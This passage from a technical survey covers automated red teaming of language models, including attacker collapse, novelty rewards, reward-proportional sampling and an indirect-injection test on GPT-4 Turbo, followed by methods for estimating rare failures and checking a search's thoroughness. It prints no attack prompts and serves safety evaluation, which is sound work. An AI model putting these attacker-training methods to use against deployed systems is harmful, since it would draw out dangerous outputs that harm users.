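In practice, attackers usually become much less varied than the formula implies, because they learn only from prompts they happen to write. Suppose an attacker initially writes one kind of effective prompt 1 time in 100 and another, equally effective, 1 time in 10,000. Its first 1,000 prompts will include about ten of the first kind, but there is only about a 10 per cent chance that they include any of the second. Training then makes the first kind more common and everything else rarer. If the first kind grows to 90 per cent of the output and everything else shrinks in proportion, the second falls to about 1 in 100,000, which makes the search ten times less likely to find it than before training.

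In an extreme case, Lee and colleagues trained an attacker against Gemma-2b-it, a small open model, with a standard reinforcement learning method and the usual penalty. About 98 per cent of the attacker's prompts produced a harmful response, but the prompts were almost identical. They all failed on nine of ten other models, though 91 per cent worked on the tenth.

A success rate can hide an attacker's lack of variety. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave each attacker ten attempts per goal. When they counted only the best attempt, a collapsed attacker and a much more varied one both scored 100 per cent.

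The experiments described here attacked models released between 2019 and 2024, so their success rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the collapse comes from how the attacker learns, and work from 2026 still treats it as unsolved.

### Rewarding novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, proposed paying the attacker for prompts unlike its earlier ones. They added three terms to the reward:

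1. A bonus for randomness in what the attacker writes.
2. A penalty for sharing short runs of words with earlier prompts.
3. A penalty for being close in meaning to earlier prompts, measured with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

On three models with little safety training, the attacker found at least as many effective prompts as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and its prompts were more varied. The randomness bonus did little by itself. An attacker can choose randomly among the same few prompts, whereas the other two terms depend on what it has already tried.

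They also attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, whose developers had trained it to avoid toxic responses, and found 196 prompts that a classifier counted as successes. But the four examples in the paper's main text are harmless questions with confused answers, one of which denies that college football is a real activity. The classifier gave them toxicity scores between 51 and 94 per cent. None is clearly toxic, so some of the 196 may be classifier errors rather than model failures. Beutel and colleagues warn of this risk in automated red teaming generally.

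Later tests were less favourable. Lee and colleagues used a different classifier and found that the novelty method produced no effective prompts for either Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat. *DiveR-CT* reports that novelty rewards encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues. The reward weights also need tuning, since too much reward for novelty produces prompts that are new but useless.

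### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues instead trained the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to

$$R(x) = c(x)^a\,p_0(x)^b$$

where $c$ is the classifier's average score for the model's responses and $p_0$ the probability of the prompt under an ordinary language model. The exponents $a$ and $b$ are difficult to set. If $a = 1$, halving a prompt's score halves its weight. If $a = 10$, halving the score divides the weight by 1,024, and the attacker concentrates on the few best prompts.

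They therefore added a second stage. They collected every first-stage prompt that was effective and natural enough, then went back to the original attacker and trained it to imitate the collection. Every prompt in the collection counts equally, which flattens the distribution much as flattening the inputs does in ordinary sampling. Against Gemma-2b-it, the share of effective prompts rose from 12 to 85 per cent. On the ten other models, between 23 and 77 per cent of the prompts worked. However, a kind of failure with 1,000 prompts in the collection still outweighs one with ten, and a kind that the first stage never found is missing.

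The variety also helped fix the model's failures. Lee and colleagues trained separate copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse the prompts that each method had found. The copy trained on the varied prompts was best at resisting prompts from the other reinforcement learning methods, while the other copies remained vulnerable to the varied prompts.

*DiveR-CT* argues that sampling in proportion to reward gives the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of prompt during training. The attacker can learn to match the reward only on the kinds of prompt it has already tried. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, add that these attackers are unstable to train and can collapse too, especially when the reward is noisy. One cause is that training has to estimate the constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities $R(x)/Z$ add up to one. Their version avoids this by comparing prompts in pairs,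 since $Z$ cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. It also limits the influence of noisy rewards and discourages gibberish. They report more successful and more varied attacks than earlier methods.

### Varying the goals before training

Beutel and colleagues separated the choice of what to look for from the search itself. They had a language model write thousands of specific goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success. They then trained an attacker model on all the goals, so it could not get the full reward by repeating one prompt. In the multi-step version, the attacker made several attempts at each goal and got more reward when an attempt differed from the previous ones. Another version compared only the style of the attempts, by removing the part of each embedding that reflected the goal.

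They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo with attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. In this table, diversity is zero if all prompts are the same.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
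| Varied goals, several steps | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, several steps, style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The success rates count any unsafe response, but responses met the assigned goal only 15 per cent of the time for the single-step attacker and 3 per cent for the multi-step ones. This is partly because the reward averaged a score for meeting the goal with a score for any unsafe content, so an attacker could get half the reward while ignoring the goal. Multiplying the scores would have prevented this, though it might have made training harder.

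A second experiment supports this explanation. It tested whether GPT-4 Turbo would follow irrelevant instructions hidden in material it had looked up. Here, success was judged only by whether an attack met its assigned goal. The trained attackers succeeded in 32 to 42 per cent of attempts, and their prompts were nearly as varied as those of the untrained attacker (0.20 to 0.21, compared with 0.23).

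Varying the goals, like giving each scenario the same effort, covers only the kinds of failure that a person or a language model identified in advance.

### Investigators that avoid their earlier finds

Li and colleagues trained investigators one after another, each with a penalty for repeating the previous ones. The investigator receives a target response $y$ and writes a prompt $x$ that should produce it. In round $i$, its reward is

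$$\log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p^{(i-1)}(x \mid y)$$

where $p_m$ is the model under test and $p^{(i-1)}$ is the average of the earlier investigators. The first term is high when the prompt works and the second when the earlier investigators would rarely have written it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, as in one of their experiments, a prompt with a log-probability of −60 under the earlier investigators gets 25 points more than one at −10. A separate penalty keeps the investigator from earning this bonus with gibberish.

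This penalty works like the bulge that engineers add around a known design point, but it doesn't require a measure of distance between prompts, and each new investigator starts again from the same initial model. The penalty can still cover too small an area. An investigator that has collapsed onto one wording gives almost no probability to slight variations of it, so the next investigator can produce one of those variations with little penalty. Li and colleagues found that penalties based on such investigators were ineffective, so they used an earlier, more varied version of each investigator.

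In a test on ordinary web text, the first round reduced the investigator's entropy, a measure of variety, from 0.90 to 0.40, because the investigator mostly wrote prompts asking the model to repeat the target. The investigators from the next three rounds found other approaches, and their entropies were between 1.1 and 2.6. These later investigators remained effective on harmful requests, where the four rounds succeeded for 98, 88, 80 and 86 per cent of the targets.

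Another test tried to make Llama-3.1 8B endorse common misconceptions. Each of three rounds succeeded for 84 to 85 per cent of the misconceptions, and the three together succeeded for 93 per cent. Part of that gain may come from the additional attempts, because three rounds allowed 75 prompts per misconception instead of 25. After the first few rounds, more rounds brought limited gains.

### Estimating very rare outputs

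Even a varied search doesn't measure how often a model will fail. Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating this on models with one, two or four layers, which were small enough to check the estimates by brute force. For each input distribution, they chose 256 tokens that the model produced with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. With that many random inputs, a model would produce a 1-in-a-billion token about 0.00007 times on average.

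They estimated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so estimates of probabilities that small are uncertain by roughly half.

One approach was to search for inputs that produce the token and then reweight them. This gave the best results on average, but the estimate is zero when the search finds no such input, so the approach misses whatever the search misses.

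The other approach doesn't need a successful input. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives $n^2$ artificial activations from $n$ inputs, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

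Methods that estimate an output's probability without searching for an input that produces it were less accurate in the experiments, but Wu and Hilton explain why they are still worth developing. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because all codes are about equally likely.

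Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, continue this work on similarly small models. They criticise the original comparison for adjusting each method's estimates with the help of the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. The adjustment was necessary because the measure of error,

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, is infinite when the estimate is zero. It also treats errors unequally. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. Their replacement stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much worse underestimates are.

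The new estimator is a form of subset simulation that uses the Langevin steps described earlier to move through activations instead of text. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Neither method gives the developer a prompt to investigate, and an activation that produces the rare output may not correspond to any text.

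### Forecasting from a smaller sample of queries

Jones and colleagues wanted to use a few hundred or thousand test queries to predict what would happen in a large deployment. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so even a query that seems safe has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if each of 100,000 queries has only a 1 in 100,000 chance, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one bad response.

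Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest test queries. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same factor. The following invented example uses two measured values instead of ten:

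| Queries | Riskiest query | Same, with a different second value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 | 0.18 |

The exponent goes from −6 to −4 in the first column, so it shrinks by a third each time. The last column shows how much the forecast depends on a few queries at the top of the sample.

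The main experiment used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The queries asked several versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for instructions on making dangerous substances, and the behaviour being forecast was a specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test queries, was too low 72 per cent of the time.

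The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72 per cent of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by more than 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of over 3,000. A developer can therefore expect most forecasts to be useful and some to be badly wrong. In a smaller test that sampled complete responses, the forecasts were right three-quarters of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

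The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, which isn't true if people adapt their prompts to the model. Jones and colleagues also tested only deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the sample, and real ones can be far larger. They see optimisation as a complement that makes different errors. An optimiser can find failures too rare ever to come up in deployment, and it can miss others by searching the wrong kind of input or stopping at a local optimum.

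A forecast also can't include a kind of query that the sample doesn't contain. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 uses an unusual approach that nearly always works. A sample of 1,000 has a 98 per cent chance of containing no such query, and the approach can't be inferred from the other queries. In a deployment with 100,000 queries, the chance that at least one person uses it is 86 per cent.

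## Checking a finished search and reporting it

The list of failures from a finished search doesn't show how many the search missed. Anyone judging whether the search was thorough can ask for five checks: repeating it with other random seeds, repeating it from a different starting distribution, running an independent random test set, planting known failures for the search to find, and comparing the results with those of a second search.

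### Other seeds and other starts

The simplest check is to repeat the search with new random seeds. If the second list of failures differs from the first, the search was too short. If the lists agree, both searches may still have missed the same failures, because they used the same starting distribution, step length and severity measure. In the two-peak example, five batches of twenty runs together miss the rare failure 54 per cent of the time, the same as a single batch of 100.

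The second check changes only the starting distribution. Twenty starts drawn uniformly between −5 and 5 miss the rare failure 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for twenty drawn from the input distribution.

Points spread evenly in one set of coordinates can be unevenly spread in another, so even a change of coordinates can matter. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, tested a simulated surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye through a fixed entry port. The input is the needle's initial position, and a test fails if, for example, the tip enters tissue it should avoid. They sorted the failures into seven patterns by the regions the tip passed through before the first violation.

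They first described the needle by the position of its tip in space. In 18,412 random tests, this gave 943 failures, all with the same pattern. When they instead described it by two angles and an insertion depth, the same number of tests gave 624 failures, but with six different patterns. The difference may be partly because spreading tip positions evenly through a volume puts very few of them near the port. Along any one direction, only 0.1 per cent of such positions fall in the shallowest tenth of the depth range, compared with 10 per cent if depth is drawn evenly.

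### An independent random test set

For the third check, the tester draws new inputs from the input distribution, runs them, and sorts any failures into known and new kinds. If any are new, the search missed them. If none are, the number of tests gives an upper bound on how often the missed failures occur. Jiang and colleagues used a rule of this type to choose 4,603 tests per run. If that many random tests all pass, the failure probability is below 0.1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The same calculation works for a system with known failures if the tester counts only the new kinds.

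In the two-peak example, about 350 of 4,603 random inputs hit the common failure, and there is a 76 per cent chance that none hits the rare one. If none does, the tester can correctly conclude that unknown kinds of failure have a combined probability below 0.1 per cent, but can't conclude that there are none. The same applies to larger test sets, such as the 100,000 inputs that Dawson and Fan used.

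The test set has to stay separate from the search. A tester who looks at the results and then improves the search needs a new test set to check the improved version.

### False convergence

Random testing can also expose *false convergence*, in which an estimate of the failure probability settles on a wrong value. Xing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HOLMES*, found two clear cases when they compared their method with eight others. The task was to estimate how often small manufacturing variations make a computer memory array too slow to read. The arrays had 108 to 1,152 varying parameters.

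Many such methods look for the most probable failing input, draw samples around it and reweight them. Under the study's stopping criterion, the method stops when the standard deviation of the last few estimates, divided by their average, is small enough.

| Method | Parameters | Estimated failure rate | Rate in random testing | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 756 | 0.0000113 | 0.00879 | 99.9% |
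| MNIS | 864 | 0.00556 | 0.00736 | 24.5% |

The first estimate had become stable even though it was almost 800 times too low, and the second had met the stopping criterion. Xing and colleagues could tell that both were wrong only because they had also run 70,200 random simulations of the first array and 61,000 of the second.

The criterion checks whether recent estimates agree, and they will agree if the method keeps sampling around the same wrong input. Suppose a tester in the two-peak example has found only the rare failure and samples from a narrow bell curve around −4. Every large batch gives an estimate close to 0.000059. The true failure probability is 0.076, so this stable estimate also has a relative error of 99.9 per cent.

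Repeating a search with new seeds doesn't help if every repeat samples around the same input. Xing and colleagues repeated their method with five seeds, and the estimates for each array had a standard deviation of only 2.5 to 4 per cent of their average. This agreement is reassuring because the averages were also within about 3 per cent of the random-testing results. Without that comparison, the agreement could just as well have been false convergence.

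Relatively few random tests can expose a large error. For the array with 756 parameters, a set of 1,000 random inputs would contain about nine failures at the true rate, but at the estimated rate only about one such set in 90 would contain any. Small errors are much harder to check. The 61,000 simulations of the other array produced about 450 failures, so the failure rate calculated from them has a standard error of about 5 per cent. That is precise enough to reveal an error of 24.5 per cent, but not to confirm the 0.1 per cent error that Xing and colleagues report for their own method on this array.

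As a useful safeguard, the method keeps drawing some samples from the input distribution while it concentrates on the failures it has found. However, it assumes a single dominant failure region, so it isn't designed to find several.

### Planting failures

The fourth check directly measures how much a search misses. The tester changes a copy of the system so that it fails in known places, runs the same search on the copy, and counts how many of the planted failures the search finds. If the search finds all 20 failures in a random sample, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would find at least 86 per cent of failures of that type.

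However, the unknown failures may be of a different type from the planted ones. Suppose the tester plants a failure at 0 in the two-peak example and makes its slopes as steep as those of the rare failure. Every start between −2.5 and 0.5 then leads to it, which gives it a basin share of 69 per cent, and twenty runs practically always find it. This doesn't show whether twenty runs would find a failure with a share of 0.62 per cent. A better test is to plant failures of different widths at different distances from normal operation and report the recovery rate for each group.

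Planting also changes the surface. In this example, it reduces the common failure's basin share from 99 to 31 per cent, so results from the altered copy don't belong in the counts for the real system.

The tester also has to know which failures the planted fault caused. Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of their robot's controller, one with a known defect that appeared only when two motors were close to their limits. Random testing gave almost the same failure rate for both versions, 3.33 per cent with the defect and 3.39 per cent without it. Among tests near the motor limits, the rates were 6.1 and 4.3 per cent, but with about 750 tests of each version, that difference could easily be due to chance. A genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the inputs that seem most likely to fail, ran more than 10,000 tests of each version near the limits. In those tests, the failure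 rate was 95.5 per cent with the defect and 93.7 per cent without it.

Jiang and colleagues could not tell which individual failures came from the planted fault, because other faults produced the same outcomes. A tester with a deterministic simulator can often find out by rerunning each failing input on the version without the planted fault. If the input passes there, the failure depended on the planted fault.

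Another option is to test the search on a problem small enough to check completely. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, did this with a controller that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees. They simulated all 1,152 combinations of six parameters, then replayed their search on the recorded results. The controller failed in most trials, so the hard part was finding the 195 successes, which is the same kind of problem as finding isolated failures in a system that usually works.

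The search used 631 trials and found 181 of the 195 successes, or 93 per cent, but it found successes in only four of the six regions that contained any. Each region is one of the twelve combinations of two parameters, the speed and heading at which the controller moves to its next step.

At one of the two combinations it missed, the search tried 36 of the 96 possible trials, and none succeeded. A random choice of 36 would have missed all 12 successes there only about once in 450 times. The search concentrates on the extremes of each parameter's range and on the neighbours of successes it has already found, so the gap was systematic. A recovery test should therefore count failure modes as well as failing inputs.

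### Comparing two independent searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and seeing how many fish are in both. A tester can do the same with two searches. Suppose the first finds 8 failures, the second finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second search has found half of the first one's failures. If it has also found half of all failures, its 6 failures imply a total of 12:

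$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers found by each search and $m$ is the number in common. Together, the searches have seen $8+6-4 = 10$ different failures, so the estimate is that two are missing.

With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. If there are 12 failures and the two searches find 8 and 6 of them at random, they have exactly 4 in common only 45 per cent of the time. With 3 in common, the estimate would be 16, and with 5 it would be 9.6.

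A more serious problem is that some failures are easier to find than others, usually for both searches. If the first search finds failure $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the second with probability $q_i$, the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i \,\sum_i q_i}{\sum_i p_i q_i}$$

This estimate equals the true number if the two probabilities are unrelated across failures. If failures that are easy for one search to find are also easy for the other, the denominator is larger and the estimate is too low. Suppose a system has 24 failures. Both searches always find four of them, and each search has a one in five chance of finding any of the other 20. Each then finds 8 on average, with 4.8 in common, so the estimate is about 13. Failures that neither search can find don't affect the estimate.

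For the surgical robot, with the needle described by angles and depth, random testing found six failure patterns. A systematic search with one test in every cell of a grid found three, all among those six. The formula gives a total of $6 \times 3/3 = 6$, which suggests that nothing is missing, but the genetic search found a seventh.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this method for *fuzzing*, which looks for software flaws by running a program on many random or altered inputs. It argues that the two samples are not independent and that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate. If the tester fails to match one of the 4 common failures, the estimate rises from 12 to 16. If the tester wrongly matches two different failures, it falls to 9.6.

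The comparison is still useful if the searches differ as much as possible, for example in their starting distribution, optimiser and severity measure. Ideally, different people run them without seeing each other's results. But both searches usually depend on the same simulator. When Chandra Shekar and colleagues drove the manoeuvre with a real car, its peak roll angle was 8 to 11 times what their simulator had predicted. Even many searches in that simulator could miss a failure caused by too much roll. It is therefore safest to read an estimate of 12 as "about 12, and quite possibly more".

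### Coverage measures

Testers often cite a *coverage* figure to show that a search was thorough, but these figures measure very different things. The simplest ones count the parameter values tested. Chandra Shekar and colleagues' search scored the maximum of 1 on such an index because it had tried every value of every parameter, but it missed the successes at two of the six combinations.

Jiang and colleagues used a stricter measure. They divided the robot's possible starting positions into 5,075 cells and counted how many cells each search had visited. These are the results for the version that described the needle by angles and depth:

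| Search | Tests | Cells visited | Failures | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 5,075 | 100% | 458 | 3 |
| Random | 18,412 in four runs | 52% per run | 624 | 6 |
| Genetic | 18,412 in four runs | 12% per run | 16,477 | 7 |

The systematic search, which visited every cell, found the fewest patterns because inputs within a cell can fail in different ways. Some of the difference also comes from the number of tests. A random selection of 5,075 of the 18,412 random tests would contain about four patterns on average, only one more than the systematic search found. The genetic search also had the advantage of starting with information about risky regions from earlier tests. Even so, about 97 per cent of its failures had the same pattern, and it found the seventh pattern only once.

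Visiting cells is a measure of where the tester has looked. To measure how well a search covers the failures themselves, the tester needs a *reference set* of known failures. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, calculate the distance from each known failure to the nearest failure found by the search, and average these distances:

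$$\text{CID} = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\,\min_{a \in A}\|z-a\|$$

where $Z$ is the reference set and $A$ the set of failures found. A lower value means better coverage.

In the two-peak example, a grid with steps of 0.1 gives a reference set of 13 common failures and 5 rare ones. A search that returns all 13 common failures and none of the rare ones scores 1.50. A search that returns only the two peaks, 2 and −4, gets a better score of 0.27. The measure therefore rewards variety rather than the number of failures.

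Sorokin and colleagues used it to compare search methods on an automated parking system that has to avoid a pedestrian. The inputs were the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. They built the reference set by simulating 15,625 evenly spaced inputs, which took about 43 hours. Under their broadest definition of failure, 558 of these inputs failed. Each method then had 2,000 simulations per run.

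| Method | Failures in one example run | Average CID over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II (evolutionary search) | 429 | 0.231 |
| NSGA-II with a reward for novelty | 137 | 0.153 |
| OMOPSO (swarm search) | 57 | 0.106 |
| Random testing | 89 | 0.073 |

NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random testing, but they were clustered and covered the failing region less well. Sorokin and colleagues explain that optimisers like NSGA-II search for the best trade-offs between several severity measures, here the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed. With two measures, the best trade-offs form a curve, which cannot cover the area that the failures fill.

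This doesn't mean that random testing is the best way to find rare failures, because 3.6 per cent of the evenly spaced inputs in this experiment failed, and random testing becomes less effective as failures get rarer. Under the strictest definition of failure, which 0.4 per cent of the inputs met, random testing still had the best average, but its advantage over NSGA-II was no longer statistically significant.

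The main weakness of this measure is its reference set, as with the coverage measure used to test DiFS. A grid with steps of 0.5 could include −4.25 and −3.75 but miss the rare failure between them. A search that found only the common failure would then score well. Sorokin and colleagues recommend the measure for developing search methods on small problems, not for judging tests of arbitrary systems.

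Other measures need no reference set because they use only the distances between the discovered failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the average distance between pairs of failures. Its method uses a system that takes few resources to test, such as a simulator, to choose tests for one that takes many. In one experiment, the first system used artificial driving scenes and the second used real ones.

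They also tested a version that only explored unfamiliar scenes and did not try to predict failures. It had the highest coverage of all the versions (0.91, compared with 0.78 for the full method) but the lowest score for failures found (0.11, compared with 0.24). A few scattered failures can therefore give better coverage than a larger, more useful collection.

The average distance between failures can fall when a search finds a new kind of failure. Failures at −4 and 2 are 6 apart, and finding a third kind at −1 lowers the average to 4. The average also depends on how the tester describes the inputs, and Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a description in which distance is meaningful. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives its definition and the number of separate failures found.

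### What to put in the report

A short table can contain most of what a reader needs to judge a search. This one describes a search of the two-peak example that has missed the rare failure:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting distribution | Standard normal, the same as the input distribution |
| Search procedure | Gradient ascent with $\eta = 0.8$, stopping at the first failure |
| Number of runs | 100, in five batches with different seeds |
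| Rule for grouping endpoints | Two endpoints are the same failure if their midpoint also fails |
| Hits per failure | Failure near 2: 100 |
| Failures seen only once | None |
| Checks done | New seeds and 4,603 random inputs, with no new kind of failure |
| Checks not done | Different starting distribution, planted failures, second search |
| Basin share above which the search would probably have found a failure | 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence |

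The reported number of runs should include those that ended at harmless peaks, because leaving them out overstates the basin shares of the failures. The report should also describe the search procedure and the grouping rule, because both affect the counts.

Failures seen only once get their own line because the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share depends on them. They can also help estimate how many failures are missing. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats bugs like species in an ecological survey and estimates the number still undiscovered from those seen exactly once, $f_1$, and exactly twice, $f_2$. *STADS* (2018) evaluates estimates of this kind for fuzzing, including the *Chao1* estimator, which estimates the number of missing species as about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$.

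*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), a paper on software testing by large groups of people, gives an example in which six batches of bug reports contained 12 different bugs. Seven of the bugs appeared in only one batch and two appeared in exactly two. Chao1 adds $49/4$, or about 12, for an estimated total of 24. The paper's own model, which allows for differences between bugs and between testers, also predicts 24.

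Such estimates need checking too. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing them on artificial programs whose true total is known, and seeing whether the estimate changes when the tester counts in different units. For example, a tester could count hits per run and then per batch of ten runs. Chao1, like Good–Turing, gives zero for the search in the table because that search found none of its failures exactly once.

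From the data in the table, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 3 per cent of starts from the input distribution lead to any other peak. From the random test set, the tester can also conclude with 99 per cent confidence that other kinds of failure occur on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs. Both conclusions are true, since the actual figures are 0.62 per cent and about 1 in 17,000.

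Concluding that the system has only one failure mode would be unjustified. The rare failure is as severe as the common one, and a search and a test set like these miss it about 41 per cent of the time.
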